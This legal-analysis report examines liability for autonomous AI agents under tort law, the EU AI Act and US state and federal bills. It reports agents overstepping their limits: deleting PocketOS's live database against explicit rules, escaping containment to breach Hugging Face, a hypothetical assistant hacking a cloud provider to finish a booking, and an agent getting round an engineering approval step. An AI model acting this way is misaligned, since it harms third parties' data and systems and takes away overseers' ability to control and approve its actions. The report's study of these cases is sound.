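PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, an AI agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS in a staging environment, which is a test copy of a company's systems. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that the agent had a problem with a credential and tried to fix it without asking anyone. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds and erased the company's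 live database along with the backups.

The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. But the token could delete live data, and the cloud provider's platform did not require a second confirmation, so the agent could do much more than its instructions allowed. The agent later wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, and most headlines described an AI gone rogue. Brinsa puts more weight on the access that people had given the agent.

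PocketOS was both the deployer and the direct victim. Vicarious liability cannot help a company harmed by its own AI agent, because the company would be suing itself. PocketOS would need a claim against Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider, and each could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. A rental business that lost its bookings could sue PocketOS for breach of contract, depending on the terms. A traveler who arrived to find no car would probably have to sue the rental business.

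### An intrusion during a test

The other incident harmed an outside company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models and code. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped containment during tests, reached the open internet and breached other organizations. The law was unclear on who was liable.

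OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. Its agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so it had presumably authorized them to attack something, but not another company's live systems. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, attributes the intrusion to poor sandboxing, meaning OpenAI had not properly isolated the agents from the outside world.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, responded with an investigation. On September 30, a senior official said the agency would demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that had examined some of the incidents for the two developers. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. It also reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market debut,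 warned of significant and unpredictable legal risks from agentic AI.

### Ferguson's refusal to blame the agent

Five days earlier, at a Reuters event in Austin, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Brinsa reports his view that people do not blame a tool that has only carried out an order. Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what someone told it to do. According to the Milwaukee Sun, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if those tests result in hacks.

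None of this is binding law, and Ferguson has argued for limits on developers' liability. In 2024, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company is not liable for offering a product that others could misuse unless it knows or has reason to know that they will. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025.

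Brinsa's account of the audit trails also doesn't fit PocketOS, where the agent broke its written rules. He answers that the agent never exceeded its access. That is a good reason to hold someone responsible for the access, but it doesn't mean the agent did as it was told.

Treating an AI agent as a tool prevents a company from blaming the agent, as California's AB 316 does. But treating it as a tool also rules out vicarious liability for the agent's mistakes, so the victim has to show that the company itself did something wrong.

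Hacking laws are also hard to apply because they depend on intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authority. If nobody at OpenAI meant to access Hugging Face's systems, it may be hard to show that anyone broke that law.

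In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court considered whose state of mind matters when software acts. A technical glitch had led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer knew when writing the program, and upheld the trades. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognized the rate as a mistake. IMDA's working group pointed out that those programs followed fixed rules. An AI agent may do something its programmer never considered, so asking what the programmer intended may produce no answer, and a company could use that to disclaim liability.

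### Frolic and detour

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) sets out the traditional legal distinction between two ways employees depart from their instructions. A detour is a minor departure from the job, while a frolic takes the employee outside it altogether. If the furniture shop's driver goes two streets out of the way to buy coffee and hits a pedestrian, that is probably a detour, and the shop is still liable. If the driver takes the van to another city to visit a friend, that is a frolic, and the shop is not liable for an accident on the trip.

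An employee who disobeys instructions is not necessarily on a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English bus driver pulled across the path of a rival's bus, although his employer had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, though in a way it had forbidden.

The deletion at PocketOS resembles *Limpus* more than a frolic, because the agent was trying to get past an obstacle in its assigned work and chose a forbidden way to do it. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. A human security tester who attacked the wrong company's network would be doing the employer's kind of work, but on a target the employer never chose. A court would probably find the attack within the scope of employment if the tester was still trying to complete the test.

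Yao would treat it as a "computational frolic" when an AI agent replaces its user's goal with a new one, as when a companion chatbot drifts, unprompted, into encouraging self-harm. The user would then not be responsible for what the agent did, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

The comparison is awkward because the frolic rule assumes an employee with a private life. If the employer is not liable, the victim can still sue the employee, but if a deployer is not liable, the victim can sue only the companies that supplied the AI agent. Yao relies on product liability to fill this gap, but Ramakrishnan notes that it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. It would not cover harm from a model that escaped from its developer's internal tests, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

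### Risks that come with the activity

*Bushey*, the case of the drunk sailor who damaged a drydock, offers a better test for AI agents because liability depends on whether the harm was characteristic of the employer's activity, rather than on motive. Judge Henry Friendly distinguished this test from foreseeability in negligence, which concerns the particular dangers a careful person would take precautions against. A business can also expect its activity to cause some harm over the years, whatever precautions it takes.

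Under this standard, PocketOS's loss is a characteristic risk of letting software with access to a cloud account change a company's systems, and the Hugging Face intrusion is a characteristic risk of testing how well AI agents can hack. OpenAI could not avoid liability under *Bushey* by showing that it never wanted its agents to leave the test, just as the government could not avoid liability by showing that the sailor's act did not benefit the Coast Guard.

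The test's result is less certain in Ramakrishnan's example of an AI agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger, because it depends on how the activity is defined. Defrauding someone in an unrelated conversation is not a typical risk of shopping, but almost any online wrong could be a typical risk of running an autonomous AI agent with internet access.

A court could reduce this uncertainty by looking at what the deployer gave the agent access to. An agent with an email account and an unrestricted browser can harm strangers in many more ways than one that can only order from three approved shops. Deployers would then have a reason to limit access, which PocketOS's written rules did not do. But *Bushey* is about vicarious liability, and courts have not accepted that an AI agent can commit the wrong that such liability requires. For now, the case is more useful as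 an argument for changing the law than as a basis for a claim.

### Singapore's midnight booking

IMDA's group examined a similar problem in detail, using a hypothetical case. Company Y sells an AI agent that works as a personal assistant and operates a computer by clicking and typing. Y states in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for what it does.

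Alice uses the assistant for everyday tasks. She gives it access to a document with her phone number and credit card details, stored with a cloud provider called Z. With each new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

One day Alice tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The document with her personal details is stored with Z, whose service is down for maintenance, so the assistant breaks into Z's servers to get the details. The intrusion causes more downtime and costs Z money. It also exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the assistant recognizes that it should consult Alice, but notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

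The group heard about a similar case at a real company. An AI agent had fixed a bug, but the head of engineering had to approve the change before it went live. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

### Who was negligent?

Z and its customers would first have to show that someone owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that each company's carelessness could foreseeably harm Z and its customers, but Singapore law also requires proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship. Z had no dealings with Y, and if Y owed Z a duty, it might owe one to everyone on the internet. Members argued for a duty on the grounds that these companies intend people to use their products at scale, and that the companies with the most control should have potential victims in mind.

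If a court did find a duty, it would ask whether each party had taken reasonable care over what it controlled. The group's suggestions are summarized below.

| Party | Part in the case | What reasonable care might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplied the model that planned the steps | Training the model to follow instructions, blocking illegal actions and disclosing known weaknesses |
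| Tool provider | Supplied the software that operated the browser | Possibly blocking sites known to be harmful, though the tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | Built the assistant and provided it to Alice | Testing for disobedience and illegal acts, providing ways for users to approve actions, and warning of remaining risks |
| Alice | Used the assistant | Giving sensible instructions, which she did, and perhaps watching the assistant work |
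| Z | Stored the documents | Standard security, which it had, and perhaps measures aimed at AI agents |

The group thought Alice should meet only the standard of a reasonable nontechnical user. Watching the assistant constantly would be a heavy burden and would defeat much of the purpose of having it book a class while she slept.

Z would also have to prove that a particular failure caused its loss. The model's training, Y's safeguards and Alice's instructions all influenced what the assistant did. The assistant's written reasoning suggests that better instructions from Alice would have made no difference, since it had disregarded a clear one. But such reasoning does not always accurately describe how a model reached its decision. Z might need access to Y's code and the developer's training data to find out more, and some members thought it might be impossible to establish what had gone wrong.

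The group recognized that the intrusion could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and its customers would recover no damages in negligence.

### What has to be foreseeable

Foreseeability matters at several points in this analysis, but the test is not always the same. To establish a duty, a claimant generally has to show that carelessness could foreseeably cause harm. To recover a particular loss, the claimant must show that the type of loss was foreseeable, but usually not that the way it happened was.

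IMDA's paper cites a Singapore decision that follows *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case. Workers had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. His claim succeeded because burns are a foreseeable type of harm from a paraffin lamp, even though nobody would have predicted the explosion.

An AI agent's unpredictability is therefore less of a problem for claimants than it first appears. Anyone who lets software alter a company's systems can foresee that it may destroy data, and claimants would not have to show that PocketOS could have foreseen its agent searching an unrelated file for a token.

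The midnight booking is harder because foreseeability depends on how a court describes the harm. If the court describes it as financial loss, an assistant with a credit card could foreseeably cause it. If the court describes it as loss from a break-in, Y can argue that nobody expects software that books restaurants and classes to commit one. The group considered it arguable that the hack was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation.

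Some members replied that AI agents are already known to behave unexpectedly, so companies that develop or use them have foreseen and accepted that risk. Y's own terms contain such a warning. Y could therefore foresee that something might go wrong, but a court would still need to find that it could foresee a definite type of harm. Otherwise, foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

The group met between March and May 2026, before the intrusion into Hugging Face. A company that released a similar assistant now would find it harder to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, although it could point out that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test and its own product was only booking classes. As more incidents become public, the argument that a harm was unforeseeable will weaken for familiar types of harm, but it will remain available when a general-purpose AI agent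 causes a type that nobody has seen before.

### Strict liability and the group's disagreement

Under strict liability, Z and its customers would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The group considered making several companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, jointly liable. A victim could claim the full loss from any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Alternatively, the law could name one company to pay first, based on its resources or its closeness to the victim.

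In the hypothetical case, Y might pay Z and then seek a contribution from the model developer. Y and the developer would still have to argue about training, testing and safeguards, but Z would already have its money. The group expected that choosing which companies to include, and which should pay first, would be complex.

Members disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents. Supporters said it would compensate victims, make people more confident about using AI agents, and encourage companies to build narrower and safer products. Opponents feared that companies would stay out of some markets because a general-purpose agent can cause harm that spreads widely and unpredictably. They also thought users might become careless, and that the rule would treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't.

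The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a careful company's agents would cause less harm and so it would pay less than a careless one. Suppose an approval system would cost Y $200,000 a year and reduce the expected cost of intrusions from $1 million to $300,000. If Y had to pay for every intrusion, buying the system would save it $500,000 a year overall. The objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness, since a company that did everything reasonable would still have to pay. Some members answered that such a company had chosen to release an AI agent it knew to be unpredictable.

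The group also disagreed about the strict liability rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Under that rule, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto land in a non-natural use is liable if it escapes and causes damage, even if the landowner was careful. In the original case, water from a reservoir flooded a neighboring mine. Some members saw a useful analogy with unexpected behavior by AI agents, but others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous things. The analogy is weak for an assistant that books classes. It is stronger for a developer that deliberately runs agents with hacking skills inside a supposedly sealed test, though a court would still have to extend a rule about land to computer networks.

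As a compromise, lawmakers could limit strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, or cap the amount. They could also limit how far it extends from the original act, which the group called "one-hop" or "two-hop" liability. A one-hop rule might cover Z but not the customers whose documents leaked, even though those customers did not cause their loss and could not have prevented it.

### A fixed rule on duty

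Several scholars would rather adjust negligence law than replace it. Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026) focuses on personal injury lawsuits against developers in the US. In one example, an AI agent that controls a home's appliances turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers serious burns.

In some states, the developer could argue that it owed no duty because nobody could have foreseen this chain of events. Abungu wants courts to decide foreseeability for the whole category instead, by accepting that autonomous AI agents may foreseeably cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. The details of the accident would then not prevent a duty from arising, but courts would still examine them when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was closely enough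 connected to the injury.

Abungu justifies the rule by arguing that AI behavior does not have to be opaque and unpredictable. Developers choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand and predict, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability when someone gets hurt.

The rule would help injured people, but only to a limited extent. US judges normally decide whether a duty exists, while juries usually decide carelessness and causation, so more injured people would get to present their case to a jury. But the developer could then repeat its argument that the events were unforeseeable. Abungu notes that Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly at that stage.

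The rule would not help the claimants in PocketOS, Hugging Face or the midnight booking, because nobody suffered a physical injury. It is also less useful against deployers, because a deployer such as a hospital already owes its patients a duty of care, whether or not it uses an AI agent to schedule surgery. Abungu's reasoning could still apply to a deployer's own choices. A deployer does not design the model, but it decides how much freedom and access to give the agent, and it should not be able to rely on the resulting unpredictability.

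### Letting the behavior speak for itself

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine addresses a later stage of the case. Normally, a judge can end a negligence case before it reaches a jury if the claimant has no evidence of what the defendant did wrong. The doctrine would let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction.

Breaking into another company's computers would count as a clear malfunction, because a person who did it deliberately would generally be committing a crime. Z would not need an expert to identify the flaw in the assistant's training. Ramakrishnan thinks such experts may be hard to find because many leading independent testers once worked for AI developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

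Ramakrishnan builds on res ipsa loquitur, which traditionally requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. That would be hard to show in the midnight booking, where several companies contributed to the assistant's behavior. He prefers a newer version, which requires that such an accident ordinarily result from negligence by the defendant's class of actors. This version helps a plaintiff suing a model developer, but a jury could not use it to decide whether the developer or Y was careless.

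The doctrine fits the Hugging Face case best. OpenAI developed the agents, ran the test and controlled the containment, so there is little doubt that it is the company to examine. Negligence, unlike product liability, also covers internal tests. The misbehavior was just as clear at PocketOS, but a jury would have to consider how much the company had contributed to its own loss by leaving the token where the agent could access it.

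Even a clear malfunction does not establish that the defendant owed a duty. Ramakrishnan describes an AI model that repeatedly accesses a database without damaging it, and the owner spends heavily on investigating the threat and protecting the system. Current tort law does not compensate the owner. He suggests a court could create a new duty for developers by borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hugging Face might need this duty if its main loss was the cost of dealing with the intrusion, and so might Z. Before either of them could rely on the agent's behavior, a court would have to accept both the new duty and the malfunction doctrine.

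### Reading the log

Yao proposes that courts begin with the interaction log, a timestamped record of what the user asked for, what the AI agent did and which approvals it received. In one of the paper's cases, originally reported by the New York Times, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

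Yao's method asks four questions about the harmful step. They can be applied to PocketOS and the midnight booking.

| Question | PocketOS | Midnight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, a coding task | Yes, signing up for a class |
| Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act? | Yes, the agent was trying to fix a credential problem | Yes, the assistant needed Alice's details |
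| Was the act within the agent's stated scope and permissions? | The token allowed it, but the safety rules did not | No |
| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, it deleted live data | Yes, it broke into another company's servers |

In both cases, the agent used unauthorized means to pursue an authorized goal, as Heyneman's did. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. A user who chose only the goal is generally not responsible for the means, and liability should fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent take such steps without limits or approval. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority may share the blame.

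This works well for Alice, who had asked the assistant to check with her, but less well for PocketOS, which was both the user that set the task and the deployer that controlled the agent's access. If courts applied the contractor comparison to organizations, they could also reward the wrong behavior, because a company that gave its AI agent only a goal would appear to bear less responsibility than one that specified each step. To avoid this, courts would need to require deployers to justify granting that freedom.

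The PocketOS agent's confession is poor evidence of why it deleted the database, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match the process behind its actions. Log entries showing which token the agent used, when it used it and whether anyone approved the deletion are much more reliable, and a court can rely on them without knowing what happened inside the model.

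The company that keeps the log may be the one it could hurt most. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harm they may have caused. Yao suggests that if records are missing or selective, a court could assume that what was left out would have hurt the company that controlled them, or require that company to prove its case. This would give deployers a reason to keep complete records before anything goes wrong.

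Ferguson also relies on logs, saying in Austin that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed records of who authorized a task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced. But a complete log can help a defendant. In the midnight booking, the log might show that Y had tested the assistant thoroughly, that the developer had trained it to obey instructions and that Alice had told it to ask first. Z would then know how the intrusion happened, but would have no claim in negligence against Y, the developer or Alice.

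## Statutes that write supervision into law

California legislators wrote AB 316 for software that acts by itself, but the statute would not give the cloud provider Z a claim in the midnight booking. The EU and Colorado have gone further by describing how deployers should supervise AI.

### California's AB 316

AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* gives the statute's main rule, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers model developers, firms that adapt models, and deployers. Read literally, it also covers Alice, because "used" is not limited to businesses.

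Defendants can still raise other defenses, present evidence on causation or foreseeability, and point to the fault of "any other person or entity". According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments dated September 2, 2025, clarified the bill's effect on other defenses and evidence.

AB 316 creates no liability by itself, so a plaintiff has to rely on other law, such as the Civil Code section that makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed that section as existing law when it analyzed the bill. If the customer in the refund example sued in California, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that its AI agent had picked the wrong account on its own. She would still have to prove that the retailer was careless, and even if she did, the rule against recovering purely economic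 losses could defeat a negligence claim.

A commentary on Mondaq calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its main effect may be on causation. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because another person's independent and unforeseeable act caused the harm, and AB 316 should stop a company from treating its AI agent as such a person. But the company can still use much of the same evidence to argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable. PocketOS could not defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent deleted the database by itself, but it could say that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to look for a token in an unrelated file. Judges will have to separate these two arguments even though they rest on the same facts.

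A defendant's right to blame others can also affect how much a victim collects. Suppose a jury awards a patient $100,000 for medical bills and $200,000 for pain, and assigns 60% of the fault to a clinic and 40% to its AI supplier. In California, each defendant is generally liable for all of the medical bills but only for its own share of the pain award. If the supplier is bankrupt, the patient can collect at most $220,000 from the clinic.

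A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, bars the autonomy defense in similar terms. A legislature would have to add a separate provision to create liability, and this bill does so by making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

### What the EU requires of deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifies how deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must supervise them. This category includes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It would normally include an AI agent that screens job applicants but not a retailer's refund agent.

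Suppose a German retailer uses an AI agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. Under Article 26, the retailer must use the agent according to the developer's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the agent as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use.

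Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its results, override them and stop the system safely. The developer must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

The two articles depend on each other. The retailer's overseer cannot halt an agent that has no safe way to stop, and a stop button is of little use if she needs a director's permission to press it. Article 14 requires more oversight as risk and autonomy increase, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions made entirely by software. The people assigned to oversee an agent may still be unable to catch its errors.

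A deployer can also take on the developer's duties. If the retailer bought a general-purpose office assistant and repurposed it to screen applicants, Article 25 could make the retailer the system's "provider", the Act's term for a developer. The retailer would then have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27. Stand-alone systems such as the screening agent now have until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also tightened parts of the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they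 added new prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### Using a breach to claim damages

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. These fines do not compensate people injured by a breach. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped injured people use such breaches in court, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after member states and the European Parliament failed to agree.

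Suppose the screening agent starts misreading a new type of forklift license as expired. In its instructions, the developer tells deployers to stop the agent if it misreads documents. The retailer's overseer notices the problem on Monday, but she has no authority to stop the agent, and it runs until Friday. On Wednesday it rejects a qualified driver, who is out of work for two months.

Under the withdrawn directive, the driver could have asked a court to presume that the retailer's failure to follow the instructions had led to the wrong rejection. The retailer could have rebutted the presumption, and the driver would still have had to show that the rejection lost him the job. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

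He now has to rely on national law. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes someone who culpably breaks a statute meant to protect another person liable for the resulting loss. This could help him because it covers purely economic losses such as missed wages, which Germany's general negligence provision mostly does not. US courts have a similar doctrine, called negligence per se, which treats breach of a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care. (It would not work with AB 316, which does not tell companies how to behave.)

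It is unsettled whether Article 26 protects individuals in this sense. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which supports the driver's argument. The retailer could reply that the Act relies on public authorities to enforce it, and that legislators planned and then dropped a separate directive for private claims.

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with similar questions about other products. In *Schmitt* (2017), a woman with defective breast implants sued the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The court held that the EU's medical device rules were meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a breach leads to damages. In a 2023 case about a Mercedes-Benz diesel car, the court went further and held that EU emissions rules protect individual buyers, who must be able to obtain compensation. The driver would want a German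 court to follow the second case.

If the court refused, the breach could still be evidence that the retailer had not taken reasonable care, much as a bar rule can be evidence in a malpractice case. But he would have more trouble recovering lost wages in an ordinary negligence claim. He would also have to prove that an overseer with the right authority would have stopped the agent before Wednesday, and his best evidence would be the overseer's message from Monday.

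### The EU's other approach: product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes the producer liable instead. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

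Courts must presume a defect in some cases, including when an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. This presumption resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for US negligence law. Courts must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a developer ignored Article 14, a claimant could therefore use the breach against it in a claim for damages.

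A European patient injured by a mistake in software like Doctronic's could sue the developer without having to show carelessness. The developer could still argue that the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect, or that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover.

The forklift driver could not claim under the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not lost wages by themselves. PocketOS could not claim either, because the directive is open only to individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive also does little about a sound AI agent that a deployer has connected to the wrong systems. It is therefore a poor substitute for duties on deployers, even though it makes claiming much easier for an injured patient.

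Some deployers will be liable as manufacturers. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so it could cover a hospital that built its own prescribing agent. It is less clear whether a hospital that only writes instructions for someone else's model and connects it to patient records has developed a product.

### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the original would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI and required annual impact assessments. The replacement drops both requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement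 on May 14, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

The new statute, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. That person can then ask for the name of the tool and its developer, correct inaccurate data, and request "meaningful human review", though only as far as this is commercially reasonable.

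The definition of that review is unusually specific. The reviewer must be trained for the job and have authority to change the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output.

These rights would have helped Julia Martin, the applicant whom a retailer's AI agent confused with a convicted fraudster. She could have learned who developed the software, and a reviewer who opened the court record would have seen the name James. But the review comes after the rejection and only on request, so the retailer might have filled the job by then.

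Colorado also limits how developers and deployers can shift losses by contract, though they can still buy insurance. In discrimination cases, courts must assign each company its share of the fault. A clause that indemnifies a company for its own discriminatory acts or omissions is void, with an exception for developers whose tools were used in unintended ways.

Enforcement looks weak. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year of this work, based on an estimate that it would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. Julia could not sue over a missing notice or a careless review,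 but she would keep any claims she had under existing law.

### Drafts in Congress

Federal proposals emphasize compensation more and mostly focus on developers. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, has the broadest backing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act's discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, Hugging Face might not have to prove that OpenAI had contained its agents carelessly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, so it would allow stricter state rules.

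Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, also a discussion draft, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Neither proposal seems designed for cases where the developer's model was sound but the deployer gave it far too much access.

Other proposals would apply to deployers. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

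The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer could sometimes be liable as if it were the developer. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hawley's position also puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

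### Do detailed duties produce only paperwork?

A common objection to duties like those in Article 26 is that companies will produce the required documents without supervising any better. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described something similar in US employment law. Employers responded to civil rights statutes by adopting antidiscrimination policies and complaint procedures, and judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

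The German retailer could do the same by sending a recruiter on a half-day course, naming her as overseer in a memo, and having her check 900 rejections a day on top of her usual work. At one minute each, the checks alone would take 15 hours a day, but her training certificate and the memo would still look fine in an audit.

However, specific duties give a court a standard for judging the deployer's conduct, whereas the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not say which precautions Air Canada should have taken. Under Article 26, a court can ask who the overseer was, whether she could stop the agent and what she did when it began misreading licenses. The court would probably get the figure of 900 rejections from the logs the retailer had to keep.

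Colorado's definition of human review allows a similar check. Suppose an employer's reviewers looked at 5,000 decisions, spent an average of 20 seconds on each and never changed one. If an independent test showed that 3% of those decisions were wrong, careful reviewers should have found about 150 mistakes. The employer would have trouble denying that its reviewers had simply deferred to the system. It could tell its reviewers to reverse a few decisions each week, but a court could then check whether they had reversed the right ones.

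The objection is therefore stronger against duties that a company can satisfy with a document, such as a notice or a training record, than against duties that leave evidence of what people did. It is also stronger if compliance protects a deployer from lawsuits, because the deployer then has more reason to collect certificates. Colorado's statute expressly provides that compliance is no defense to a violation of other laws. US securities law does give brokerage firms a defense, but only if they followed their written procedures.

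Even measurable duties need sensible details. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but people in Germany normally have at least three years to bring a tort claim. A deployer that kept its logs for only six months could delete the evidence of its poor supervision long before anyone sued. Colorado requires deployers to keep records showing their compliance for at least three years.

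## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Even if the German retailer gave its overseer enough training, authority and time to check every rejection, she might still miss most of the mistakes. Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's answer when other evidence contradicts it. Some of the clearest experiments involve doctors, because researchers can compare the doctors' answers with a known diagnosis.

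### Doctors who see a wrong answer

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product with so many errors might never reach a hospital, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice rather than how often they receive it.

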